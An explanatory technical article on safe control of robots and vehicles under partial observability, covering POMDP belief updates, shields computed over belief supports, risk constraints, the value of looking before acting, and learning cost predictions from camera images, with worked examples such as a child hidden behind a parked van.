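# Safe control under partial observability and hidden hazards

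## Acting safely without seeing the whole situation

A controller works under partial observability when its sensors do not detect everything that determines whether an action is safe. Most machines that move among people have this problem. A robot cannot see round a corner or into a closed box, and an automated car cannot see through the lorry in front of it. Designers must decide how the controller represents what it does not know, and how much risk it may take based on that representation.

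A delivery vehicle is driving down a residential street at 30 km/h towards a van parked at the kerb. A child may be standing behind the van, out of view and about to step into the road. The vehicle can keep its speed, slow to walking pace or stop. Keeping speed is the best choice if nobody is there, but it may kill a child who is. The vehicle has a sensor that gives some indication of what is behind the van, perhaps a radar that picks up reflections from under the chassis. The sensor sometimes misses a child who is there and sometimes detects one who isn't.

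### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- a set of states (child behind the van, no child);
- a set of actions (keep speed, slow, stop);
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
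- a reward function R(s, a), which scores each action in each state;
- a set of observations (alarm, silence);
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation but not the state itself.

What the agent can keep is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has done and observed. After each action and observation it computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

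b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the van example, suppose there is a 2% chance of a hidden child before any reading. Suppose also that the sensor detects a hidden child 80% of the time, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nobody is there. The child does not move during the reading, so only the weighing step matters.

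| | Before | Weight if silent | After silence | Weight if alarm | After alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2% | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 | 0.43% | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 | 24.6% |
| No child | 98% | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 99.57% | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 75.4% |

Although the sensor finds four children in five, only 24.6% of its alarms are true because empty vans are much more common than vans with a child inside. Out of 1,000 vans, it raises 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. A second silent reading would lower the chance of a child being inside to about 0.09%, but only if the two readings err independently. If the steel of the van blocked the signal the first time, it will probably block it again, so a second silent reading adds very little evidence that the van is empty.

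Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four squares to show the other half of the update, which carries the agent's belief forward as it moves. The third square from the left is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. The agent starts with equal belief in those three. Its moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise take it the wrong way. After it tries to go east twice without seeing the goal, its belief in the easternmost square has risen from 33% to 74%. Every observation was the same, but the agent could combine its own actions with the fact that it had not seen the goal.

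A correctly computed belief contains everything from the history that would help the agent estimate the present state. A single best guess loses some of that information. After an alarm, for example, the most probable state is still "no child", at 75.4%, so a vehicle that acted only on the most probable state would keep its speed despite a 24.6% chance that a child is there.

Some methods track only the belief support instead of the full distribution. The support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that an agent can update this set knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, without their probabilities. The support includes states with a child behind the van after either silence or an alarm. Only an observation that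 could not occur with a child present, such as a clear view of the whole space behind the van, would remove those states.

A set-based method therefore treats the two readings as equivalent, while a probability-based method calculates a risk 57 times as high after the alarm. The set-based method loses that distinction, but it doesn't depend on the 2% prior, which somebody had to estimate. If the true prior were 0.2%, the chance of a child after an alarm would be 3% instead of 24.6%, but the support would be the same. Shields, components that remove every action that could lead to a forbidden state, often use supports for this reason and for a practical one. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that exact belief tracking and planning are often intractable in continuous or high-dimensional problems, so working systems mostly approximate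 the belief or replace it with a learned summary.

*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) gave an early general treatment of the theory that robots now use. Researchers in operations research developed it and coined the name POMDP. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues brought that work into artificial intelligence and introduced a new algorithm for exact solutions. Their framework treats looking like any other action. Edging forward, for example, changes the vehicle's position and also improves its view, so a planner can weigh the benefits of looking first against the drawbacks.

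### When two situations look the same

An agent's policy must make the same choice in any two situations that have produced the same history of actions and observations, because the agent has no other information. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) includes this requirement in its definition of a strategy. For example, a vehicle may be approaching a van that hides a child in one situation and nobody in the other. Keeping its speed is too risky in the first situation, and stopping is too cautious in the second. More training does not help, because the policy receives the same input in both.

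Tossing a coin does not help either. Suppose the vehicle keeps its speed with probability p. That probability is the same in both situations, so the risk where there is a child is p, the share of needless stops where there is none is 1 − p, and the two add up to one. Randomness can help in other partially observable problems. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* includes a small example in which a memoryless agent can fail to reach its goal if it always takes the same action in states that look the same, but reaches it at an expected cost of 10 if it tosses a fair coin. This works because the agent can toss again after a wrong turn, whereas the vehicle cannot undo hitting a child.

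Real sensors usually separate the two situations to some degree. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft, give the corresponding limit for two situations that require different safe decisions:

α + β + d ≥ 1

Here α is the risk of permitting an unsafe action, β is the usefulness that the system gives up, and d is the total variation distance between the two situations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event the agent could observe. In the van example, an alarm has probability 80% with a child and 5% without, so d is 0.75 and α + β cannot be below 0.25. The obvious rule is to stop if there is an alarm and keep speed otherwise. It achieves this limit exactly, failing in 20% of the cases with a child and stopping needlessly in 5% of the cases without. A second reading with independent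 errors would lower the limit to about 0.14. The rarity of children does not affect these figures, since α and β are rates within each situation. Wan and colleagues do not claim the case d = 0 as new, and control theorists already knew it in another form.

The discussion so far assumes that the vehicle must either keep its speed or stop, but it can also slow down. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, shows that a policy valid in every state exists exactly when, for each observation, at least one action is valid in all the states that could have produced it. The condition is necessary because a policy picks one action per observation, and that action must be valid in all of those states. It is sufficient because choosing such an action for each observation gives the policy. Walking pace is acceptable on a quiet street whether or not a child is there, so the vehicle has a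 safe policy even without a sensor. It might not have one on a fast road, where a sudden drop to walking pace risks a collision from behind.

An action that is safe in every state consistent with the agent's observations keeps the agent safe but can still reduce performance. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) constructs physical states with identical observation histories and opposite best actions, and finds an unavoidable loss even when the agent knows the dynamics and optimises exactly. When such indistinguishable states share a best action, the ambiguity causes no loss. Beside the van the best actions differ, so a safe vehicle loses a few seconds at every van that hides no hazard. Such losses, or the share of safe actions that a cautious controller refuses, are called conservatism.

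Better information is the only way to reduce conservatism without adding risk, and hardware limits how much information a robot can get. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper bound on expected reward for a given sensor and task, which holds for any policy, training method or amount of computing. The bound depends on how much the sensor reveals about the state and on how well the robot could do without sensing. For example, a drone whose obstacles always leave the same gap can fly well with a very poor depth sensor. The work was motivated by the question of whether having only cameras limits a car to a lower level of safety than having more kinds of sensor, but the paper tests the method on much smaller problems and does not settle that question.

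### Hazards outside the model

The child behind the van is a hidden hazard because the agent's model allows for a child there, but its current observations do not reveal one. An unmodelled hazard is missing from the model, so the agent assigns it no probability at all. For example, the van might have a failing handbrake and roll into the road. If nobody included that state in the model, the vehicle cannot account for it when calculating its uncertainty.

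Bayesian updating does not correct the omission. If the child has a prior probability of zero, an alarm changes nothing, because 0 × 0.80 is still zero and the update attributes the alarm entirely to sensor error. A model can also produce false certainty from a sensible prior. Baisero's university lecture *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* uses a toy model of a baby who may be hungry and may cry. Feeding always works in that model, so one feeding reduces the probability of hunger to exactly zero. A real baby who refused the bottle would still be hungry, but the model's belief would have ruled that out.

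Kaelbling and colleagues studied planning "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Carr and colleagues need less, since their shield works without the probabilities, but their model must include every transition that can happen in reality. Including transitions that never happen doesn't weaken a guarantee of avoiding bad states, although it may make the agent more cautious. Designers can therefore include transitions they are unsure about, and a rolling van becomes a hidden hazard in the model once someone adds it. A proof about the model doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought of.

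### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for at least three different requirements, and the vehicle's permitted actions depend on which one its designers chose. For simplicity, we assume that the vehicle always hits a hidden child if it keeps its speed.

Carr and colleagues define safety as having exactly zero probability of reaching a forbidden state over any length of time. This rules out keeping speed after either an alarm or silence, because in both cases the support (the set of states with nonzero probability) includes a state where the child is present.

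If the probability must be **at most δ**, with δ set at 1% for each van, the vehicle may keep its speed after silence (0.43%) but not after an alarm (24.6%). The 1% limit means little unless it is clear whether it applies to a step, a trip or the life of the vehicle.

**An expected-cost limit** assigns a cost to each harmful event and requires the average total to stay below a threshold. This is the usual form in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) calls it a soft constraint because it holds on average and tolerates individual violations. Unlike a limit on the probability of harm alone, it can account for severity. One weakness is that the standard formula discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision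 100 steps ahead counts for only 37% as much as one now.

Small permitted risks add up. If each step carries a 0.1% risk and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the street example, the same arithmetic gives a 35% chance that at least one of 100 vans with silent readings hides a child. A requirement of "never" avoids this accumulation because zero risk per step remains zero over any number of steps.

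The result depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. The chance of survival would be 99.9% if all 1,000 risks had one common cause, such as a miscalibrated sensor that either fails throughout or not at all, and zero if the failures never overlapped. Wan and colleagues find a similar effect when a planner keeps submitting proposals to a safety check that wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. With independent errors, the chance that at least one unsafe proposal gets through is 40% after ten such proposals and 92% after fifty, but it stays at 5% if the errors are fully dependent. A designer who does not know how the failures are related can still keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1% by holding the risk at each step below 0.001%, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities.

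These calculations assume that the agent's behaviour is fixed, but many systems keep changing after their designers have tested them. Continual learning is learning across a sequence of tasks or changing conditions. It can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learned behaviour when it trains on something new. After a winter of learning to drive on snow, for example, a vehicle may no longer slow down beside parked vans. Simulation experiments by Coursey and colleagues suggest that it is difficult with current methods to prevent forgetting and keep to safety limits at the same time.

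## Blocking unsafe actions with proofs over a finite model

Requiring zero risk is stricter than setting a limit such as 1%, but it is easier to check. For any model with finitely many states, an algorithm can determine whether some policy keeps the agent out of every forbidden state forever. No algorithm can always determine whether some policy keeps the risk within 1% over an unlimited time. Shields therefore use the zero-risk requirement.

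### What an algorithm can decide

Finding the policy with the highest expected reward in a complete POMDP is undecidable when there is no limit on how long the agent will run. This means that no algorithm solves the problem correctly for every POMDP. Carr and colleagues cite Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) for this result and attribute the difficulty to the infinite number of possible beliefs. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, add that finding the highest achievable probability of staying safe is also undecidable, as is approximating it. Approximate planners often find good policies, but they do not prove that those policies are safe.

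A narrower question is decidable, namely whether a policy exists that has zero probability of ever entering a bad state and reaches a goal state with probability one ("almost surely"). Chatterjee and colleagues show that problems of this kind are EXPTIME-complete. This means they can be solved in time that grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

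The narrower question is easier because the exact probabilities do not affect the answer. The probability of a route to a bad state is the product of its steps' probabilities, so it is above zero whenever every step's probability is. The route therefore breaks the requirement whether its steps have a probability of 50% or one in a million. The agent is also certain to reach the goal eventually, with probability 1, if it always has at least some fixed chance p > 0 of doing so within its next n steps. Its chance of not having reached the goal after kn steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, although a smaller p can mean it takes longer.

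If some policy meets the requirement from one belief, then some policy also meets it from every other belief with the same support, meaning the same set of states with nonzero probability. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses this fact to replace infinitely many beliefs with a finite number of supports, at most 2ⁿ − 1 for a model with n states.

Slightly richer goals can make the problem undecidable again. No algorithm can determine in general whether a robot can almost surely eventually stay in one area forever, although an algorithm can determine whether it can almost surely keep returning to its charger forever. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) proves that such questions become decidable if the controller is limited to finite memory, as any real controller is.

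### A shield on six cells

Carr and colleagues' shield tracks the belief support, computes which supports are still safe, and removes any action that could lead to an unsafe one. A six-cell grid is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 (possible start) | 2 | 3 (goal) |
| **Bottom** | 4 (possible start) | 5 | 6 (pit) |

A robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor detects the goal and the pit, but cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 all look like ordinary floor. The robot starts in cell 1 or cell 4 and does not know which. For now, we assume that every move succeeds.

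The first job is to track the support. It starts as {1, 4}, and a move to the right turns it into {2, 5}.

Next, the designer computes the winning region, which is the set of supports from which some policy certainly avoids the pit and almost surely reaches the goal. All the cells in a support must look the same, so there are only 17 supports to consider: {3}, {6} and the 15 combinations of floor cells. It is easiest to work backwards from the goal:

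- {2} is winning, because moving right leads to the goal.
- {1, 2} is winning, because moving right leads either to the goal or to {2}.
- {1, 2, 4, 5} is winning, because moving up leads to {1, 2}.

Every smaller set of floor cells is also winning, because a policy that works from every cell in a set also works from any subset of it. The winning region therefore contains every support except {6}.

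Finally, the shield filters the robot's actions. With W as the winning region, it allows this set of actions from a support B:

allowed(B) = {a : every support that can follow B after action a is in W}

From {1, 4}, all four moves stay inside the region. From {2, 5}, moving right could lead to the pit, so the shield removes that move and leaves the other three. If the robot then moves up, it either goes from cell 5 to cell 2 or stays in cell 2 against the wall, so the support becomes {2}. The shield now allows the move right to the goal.

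The robot's sensor detected ordinary floor both before and after the move up, but moving right was allowed only after it. A safe policy therefore needs memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the number of memory states it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The support provides this memory compactly, because a list of n yes-or-no entries can distinguish 2ⁿ sets.

Now suppose the wheels sometimes slip and leave the robot where it was. Moving up from {2, 5} no longer removes cell 5 from the support, because a robot that slipped there is still there. The support can never lose a floor cell, so a robot that starts from {1, 4} can stay out of the pit forever but cannot reach the goal without risking a fall into the pit. The winning region shrinks from 16 supports to four: {1}, {2}, {1, 2} and {3}. If the robot only has to avoid the pit, the winning region still has 16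 supports.

A sensor that distinguishes the top row from the bottom solves the problem. The robot can keep trying to move up until it detects the top row, then keep trying to move right. It could slip every time, but this has probability zero, so the robot reaches the goal almost surely.

### Computing larger shields

The number of supports grows very quickly with the number of states. One of the grids that Junges and colleagues use has 37 states but about 1.1 billion supports, and another has 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ supports. Their algorithm avoids listing the supports. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, to find a simple policy that wins from some of them. It then counts reaching any of those supports as winning, since a winning policy from there is already known, and runs the solver again. It repeats this until the solver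 finds nothing new.

The resulting region can be smaller than the largest possible one. A smaller region restricts the agent more but is still safe, because every support in it has a winning policy. On a laptop, the algorithm finished all 12 test problems in between 2 seconds and about 13 minutes. A more direct method, which represents all the supports symbolically and checks them with standard software, finished only three within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) describes a system that saves further work by storing only the winning region and checking each action when it comes up, instead of computing the allowed actions for every support in advance.

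### What the proofs guarantee

If the agent starts inside the winning region and takes only allowed actions, it never enters a bad state. This holds however the agent chooses among those actions, even if it uses a random policy or a neural network that is still learning. For an avoid-only requirement, every support in the region must also have at least one allowed action, or the agent could get stuck.

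A shield alone doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, because the agent could obey it by moving back and forth forever. Carr and colleagues also require the policy to be "fair", meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. A policy that gives every allowed action a nonzero probability is fair. Even with a fair policy, the proof sets no limit on how many steps the agent takes to reach the goal.

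Both guarantees depend on the model's graph, meaning which transitions are possible. For a requirement to avoid bad states and reach a goal, the graph must match reality exactly. An avoid-only guarantee just needs the model to omit no real transition:

if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 in reality, then P′(s′ | s, a) > 0 in the model

The sentence introducing this theorem in the paper states the condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct. Extra transitions in the model can only enlarge the support, so it still contains the real state. However, they can invalidate a proof that the agent reaches its goal. If a door might open in the model but never opens in reality, the shield may let the agent wait in front of it forever.

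The definition allows the model to differ from reality only in its transition probabilities and rewards, so it must correctly describe what the sensors can report. If a radar can miss a child, the model has to include "no detection" as a possible reading when a child is there.

### Simulations with learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six grid environments, with models of between 37 and 5,976 states:

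- In *Refuel*, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.
- In *Evade*, an agent with a short range of vision must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. It can scan the whole grid instead of moving.
- In *Avoid*, it must get past patrolling robots whose speed is uncertain.
- In *Intercept*, it must catch a robot before that robot leaves through one of two exits.
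- In *Rocks*, it must collect a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone, and it can test a rock from the next cell.
- In *Obstacle*, it must cross a field of traps without knowing exactly where it is.

Computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. The experiments covered five deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, double DQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE). The counts of safety violations are for REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes, and are averages over the six environments:

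| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

These violation counts must be totals over the 5,000 training episodes. The original caption has "per episode", but an episode can contain at most one violation. Agents without a shield therefore broke the safety rule in about 63% of training episodes.

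The zeros are expected from the proof, because the shield and the simulated environment came from the same model. They are evidence that the software works, but not that a designer can write a correct model of a real street.

The effects on learning are more informative because no theorem predicts them. In *Obstacle*, without a shield, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. Agents that survive longer reach the goal more often, so they have more successes to learn from. But the benefit varied. In *Evade*, a shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit only from about 1% to 8%, and DQN and double DQN had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield.

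Carr and colleagues also gave some agents a state estimator without a shield. The estimator passes the current belief support to the agent as an extra observation, so the agent does not have to work out from its history where it might be. This sped up learning in some environments, but the agents still made unsafe choices. A support describes where the agent may be now, whereas a winning region also accounts for what could happen next. In *Obstacle*, they gave an unshielded agent both the support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed. The agent still did not always choose from that list, and it performed worse than a shielded agent that had only the ordinary observations.

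The experiments also tested removing the shield, because a designer may want one only for training if it is too cautious for later use or complicates the analysis of the finished agent. The experimenters either switched it off after 1,000 episodes or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. An agent that has always had a shield has never tried a forbidden action, so it has no experience of the penalty. Gradual removal lets it make a few such mistakes while the shield still prevents most of them, which probably explains why violations fell from 1,867 to 27. The paper's abstract describes agents trained with a shield as remaining safe afterwards, but even the gradual method left five violations after learning. That may be acceptable where a bad state is merely inconvenient, but it does not meet a requirement of zero violations.

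### Dividing a large problem

Computing a single shield for the whole model takes too much computation as the model grows. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts and computes a local shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border. In that part's model, the agent stops when it reaches one of these states, and the neighbouring part covers what happens next. If a part doesn't contain the goal, its local goal is to cross into a part that leads there.

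While the agent is running, the system splits the belief support among the parts. Each local shield lists the actions allowed for its share, and the agent may take only actions on every list. For example, if the agent could be in either of two rooms, its next move must be allowed in both. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that this never leads to a bad state, as long as the parts together cover every state and include all possible starting states.

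The proof does not show that the lists always share an action. If one local shield allows only a move left and another only a move right, the agent has no permitted action. A single shield over the whole model could have kept the agent out of that position.

The measured savings are large for the bigger problems:

| Environment | States in whole model | States in a part | Time for one shield | Time for divided shield |
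|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, size 6 | 37 | 26 | 1 s | 2 s |
| *Obstacle*, size 10 | 101 | 50 | 598 s | 55 s |
| *Evade*, size 8 | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| *Intercept*, size 16 | 49,235 | 10,032 | timed out | 4,601 s |
| *Evade*, size 16 | not available | 14,501 | timed out | 9,601 s |

Measured by state counts, this improves the size of problem by less than the two orders of magnitude that Carr and colleagues describe. The largest model for which they computed a single shield has 10,368 states. The largest model with a reported state count for which they computed a divided shield has 49,235, about five times as many. They report no total for the biggest version of *Evade*, which they divided into 16 parts. If no part has more than 14,501 states, the whole model has at most about 232,000, or 22 times as many as the largest single-shield model. The ratio could be much higher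 in belief supports, which they do not count for these models.

Agents with divided shields had no violations. After learning, 95% of their runs succeeded, the same as with a single shield. During learning, 75% succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with no shield. The violation counts for unshielded agents do not look like an independent replication, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper even though this paper uses four environments instead of six.

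The researchers chose all the divisions by hand, mostly by cutting grids into quarters. They suggest that software could look for weakly connected regions instead, but leave that to future work. Even the larger models are small compared with a model of a street. A model with 100 possible positions for a vehicle, 100 speeds and 100 positions for one pedestrian already has a million states.

### Missing transitions and one-in-a-million states

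The most serious objection to shields is that one transition missing from the model voids the proof. Suppose the designer of the six-cell grid assumed that moves always succeed, but the real wheels slip 10% of the time. The robot moves right, then up, and the shield computes the belief support as {2}. If the robot started in cell 4 and slipped while moving up, it is in cell 5, and the shield allows it to move right, into the pit. With both starting cells equally likely, this happens in about 4% of runs (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). A simulation based on the designer's model would not reveal the problem, because the simulated wheels would not slip either.

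Designers can add a transition whenever they are unsure whether it can happen. A running system can also detect some omissions. If a reading arrives that no state in the support could have produced, the support becomes empty and the model must be wrong. For example, a robot that slips in cell 2 on its way to the goal will detect floor where the model predicts the goal. But this check only helps if the contradiction appears before the harm occurs.

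A second objection to adding every conceivable transition is that a shield ignores probabilities, so it can block useful work to guard against a one-in-a-million state. If the robot on slippery wheels tries to move up six times, the chance that it is still in the bottom row falls to one in two million. But the support has not shrunk, and the shield still forbids the move to the right whenever the support includes cell 5.

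The simulations contain milder cases. In *Refuel*, the shield makes the rover turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. When episodes were very short, shielded rovers never reached the goal, while unshielded ones often got there in under 13 steps by taking the risk. The difference faded with longer episodes. In *Evade*, the shield mostly blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision, and the learning agent gained little from it.

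One reply is that low probabilities are less reassuring for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each make 1,000 moves a day, a one-in-a-million slip will happen about once a day. If each slip could kill someone, it is not overcautious to block moves that risk one. Another reply is that an agent can often shrink its support by getting more information. In one *Evade* run, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned the grid instead. This takes a step without reducing safety, but it requires a sensor that can rule out the dangerous state.

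When no such sensor exists, a designer can leave a rare transition out of the model and account for its probability separately. If the omitted slip has a probability of at most one in a million per move, the chance of a slip in 1,000 moves is at most 0.1%, and the shield's avoid guarantee holds in every run without one. The robot can now do useful work, but the designer needs a trustworthy estimate of the slip's probability, which the original shield did not require.

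## Weighing hidden hazards by probability and looking before acting

A designer who has usable probabilities can let a controller take small risks instead of forbidding them all. The robot on slippery wheels could move right once it is very unlikely to be in the bottom row, and the delivery vehicle could drive past a van after its radar detects nothing. The designer must then state how much risk is acceptable, and the controller must determine when more information is worth gathering before it acts.

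### Limits on average cost and on probability

A constrained POMDP adds an expected-cost limit to the usual aim of maximising reward. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, write the aim as:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] < d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor just below one, d is the budget, and E is the average over possible episodes. This version discounts only the rewards.

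A chance constraint limits a probability instead:

Pr(harm at any time in the episode) ≤ δ

A limit on the average penalty per trip can allow rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 25. One vehicle scrapes its tyres on every trip, for a penalty of 20. Another has no penalty on 999 trips out of 1,000 but kills someone on the remaining trip, for a penalty of 20,000. Both average 20, so both meet the limit. The second vehicle has a 0.1% chance of a fatal trip, so a chance constraint that allows at most 0.01% would reject it, but one that allows 1% would accept it.

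If every harmful event counts as one unit, the two kinds of limit are closely related, because the probability of at least one event is never more than the average number of events. A budget of 0.001 therefore keeps that probability to 0.1% or less. Budgets in research are usually far looser. Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, counts one unit for each unsafe step and has a standard budget of 25 per episode, so an agent can stay within budget and still do something unsafe in every episode.

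### Putting a price on harm

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so researchers often fold the constraint into the reward with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

maximise reward − λ × (cost − d)

The multiplier is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with the multiplier fixed and adjusting the multiplier, which rises when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit.

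In the van example, suppose that creeping past at walking pace loses 10 units of reward and a collision has a cost of 1, which the agent weights by λ. With a 2% chance of a child, driving on has an expected cost of 0.02, so the agent prefers to creep when 0.02λ exceeds 10, or λ exceeds 500. If λ starts at 100, the agent drives on, hits a child at one van in 50, and exceeds its cost limit until λ passes 500. Because the agent has to have collisions to find the right λ, this method is acceptable only in a simulator.

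At a penalty of exactly 500, driving on and creeping are equally good. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per van, the agent can use all of it only by driving past half the vans and creeping past the rest. A policy that makes some choices at random can therefore earn more under such a budget than any policy that doesn't. Hogewind and colleagues give this as a reason for using random policies.

### What a look is worth

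In this example, the penalty is 1,000 for a collision, 10 for creeping past the van, and 1 for each look with the radar. The radar still detects 80% of hidden children and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when no child is hidden.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.02 × 1,000 | 20 |
| Creep past | 10 | 10 |
| Look once, then drive on if silent and creep if there is an alarm | 1 + 0.004 × 1,000 + 0.065 × 10 | 5.65 |

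The 0.004 is the probability that a child is there and the radar misses them, and the 0.065 is the probability of an alarm, true or false. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected gain in future reward from an information-gathering action over the alternatives. Here the gain is 4.35 after subtracting the penalty for looking, so looking would be worthwhile with any penalty below 5.35.

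A look has value only if it could change what the vehicle does next. After an alarm, a second look has no value, even if its errors are independent of the first look's. A silent second reading would lower the probability that a child is present from 24.6% to 6.4%, but driving on would still have an expected cost of 64, so the vehicle would creep past either way. After a silent first reading, a second look is worthwhile because an alarm would make the vehicle creep instead of driving on. Adding that second look lowers the expected cost of the whole plan from 5.65 to 3.88.

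Looking also makes more actions acceptable under a chance constraint. Suppose the designer allows collisions at no more than 0.1% of vans. Driving past every van would cause collisions at 2% of them, and driving on after one silent reading would cause collisions at 0.4%. Requiring two silent readings lowers this to 0.08%, again assuming independent errors, so the vehicle can keep its speed past most vans within the limit.

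### Planning as if the uncertainty were about to vanish

Working out every possible sequence of looks and actions is too slow for large problems. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a popular shortcut called QMDP. It first solves the easier problem in which the agent can see the true state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the belief b:

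Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This would be correct if the agent learned the true state immediately after its next action. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes QMDP's result as an upper bound on the real value.

The van example shows how QMDP can favor an action that reveals nothing over a look. If the vehicle knew the state, it would creep past a child at a cost of 10 and drive past an empty van at no cost, for an average cost of 0.2. QMDP assumes that the vehicle will know the state after one step, whatever action it takes, so it scores a look at 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the vehicle could also wait for a moment with the radar switched off, at a cost of 0.9, QMDP would score the wait at 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and choose it over the look.

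| Action | QMDP score | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then creep past | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Look, then choose | 1.2 | 5.65 |
| Creep past now | 10 | 10 |
| Drive on now | 20 | 20 |

Waiting doesn't change the belief, so a vehicle that plans with QMDP at every step will wait forever. If it couldn't wait, it would choose to look, but only because looking delays the decision for a small penalty. QMDP would give looking the same score of 1.2 even if the radar were broken.

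Another shortcut, hindsight optimisation, assumes that the agent's uncertainty can never change. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out that an agent has no reason to seek information under either assumption. It can still learn something by accident, as when a vehicle gets a better view behind a van by driving along the road. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) likewise describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as incidental. QMDP is still used for serious problems, and Kraske, Ho and colleagues give the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu as an example in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026).

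Planners that account for future observations can also undervalue looking if they run out of time. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, simulates many possible futures and mostly tries actions that have done well so far. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* illustrates the problem with a standard puzzle in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. Listening at the doors delays the gold, and it helps in a simulation only if the agent then uses what it heard to open the right door. Early simulations often miss that sequence, so the planner underestimates the value of listening and stops exploring it. With unlimited time, POMCP would find the correct value.

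### Learning to predict danger from camera images

All of these calculations need a model with known probabilities. A learning agent can instead estimate the danger of each action from experience. Hogewind and colleagues did this in 2022 for simulated robots that received only 64×64-pixel colour images. Their system, Safe SLAC, learns a world model, which compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes with the robot's actions. One network, called a critic, uses the internal state to predict an action's future reward, and a second predicts its future safety cost. The policy maximises the first prediction minus λ times the second.

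The cost predictions were biased, and the bias did more harm when the same predictions also set the penalty weight λ. An agent that underestimated its collisions would choose riskier actions and be penalized too little for them. In the experiments, this prevented the agents from learning safe policies. Hogewind and colleagues fixed the problem by adjusting λ according to the cost actually incurred in each training episode.

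They tested the system on six Safety Gym tasks with the standard budget of 25, and it stayed within budget on nearly all of them. On a task with a four-legged robot, the average cost was slightly over budget until they tripled how fast λ changed, which also reduced the reward. On a task that required pushing a box to a goal, the system stayed within budget but made little progress because the box blocked the robot's camera. Older methods that used other sensors earned much more reward on that task.

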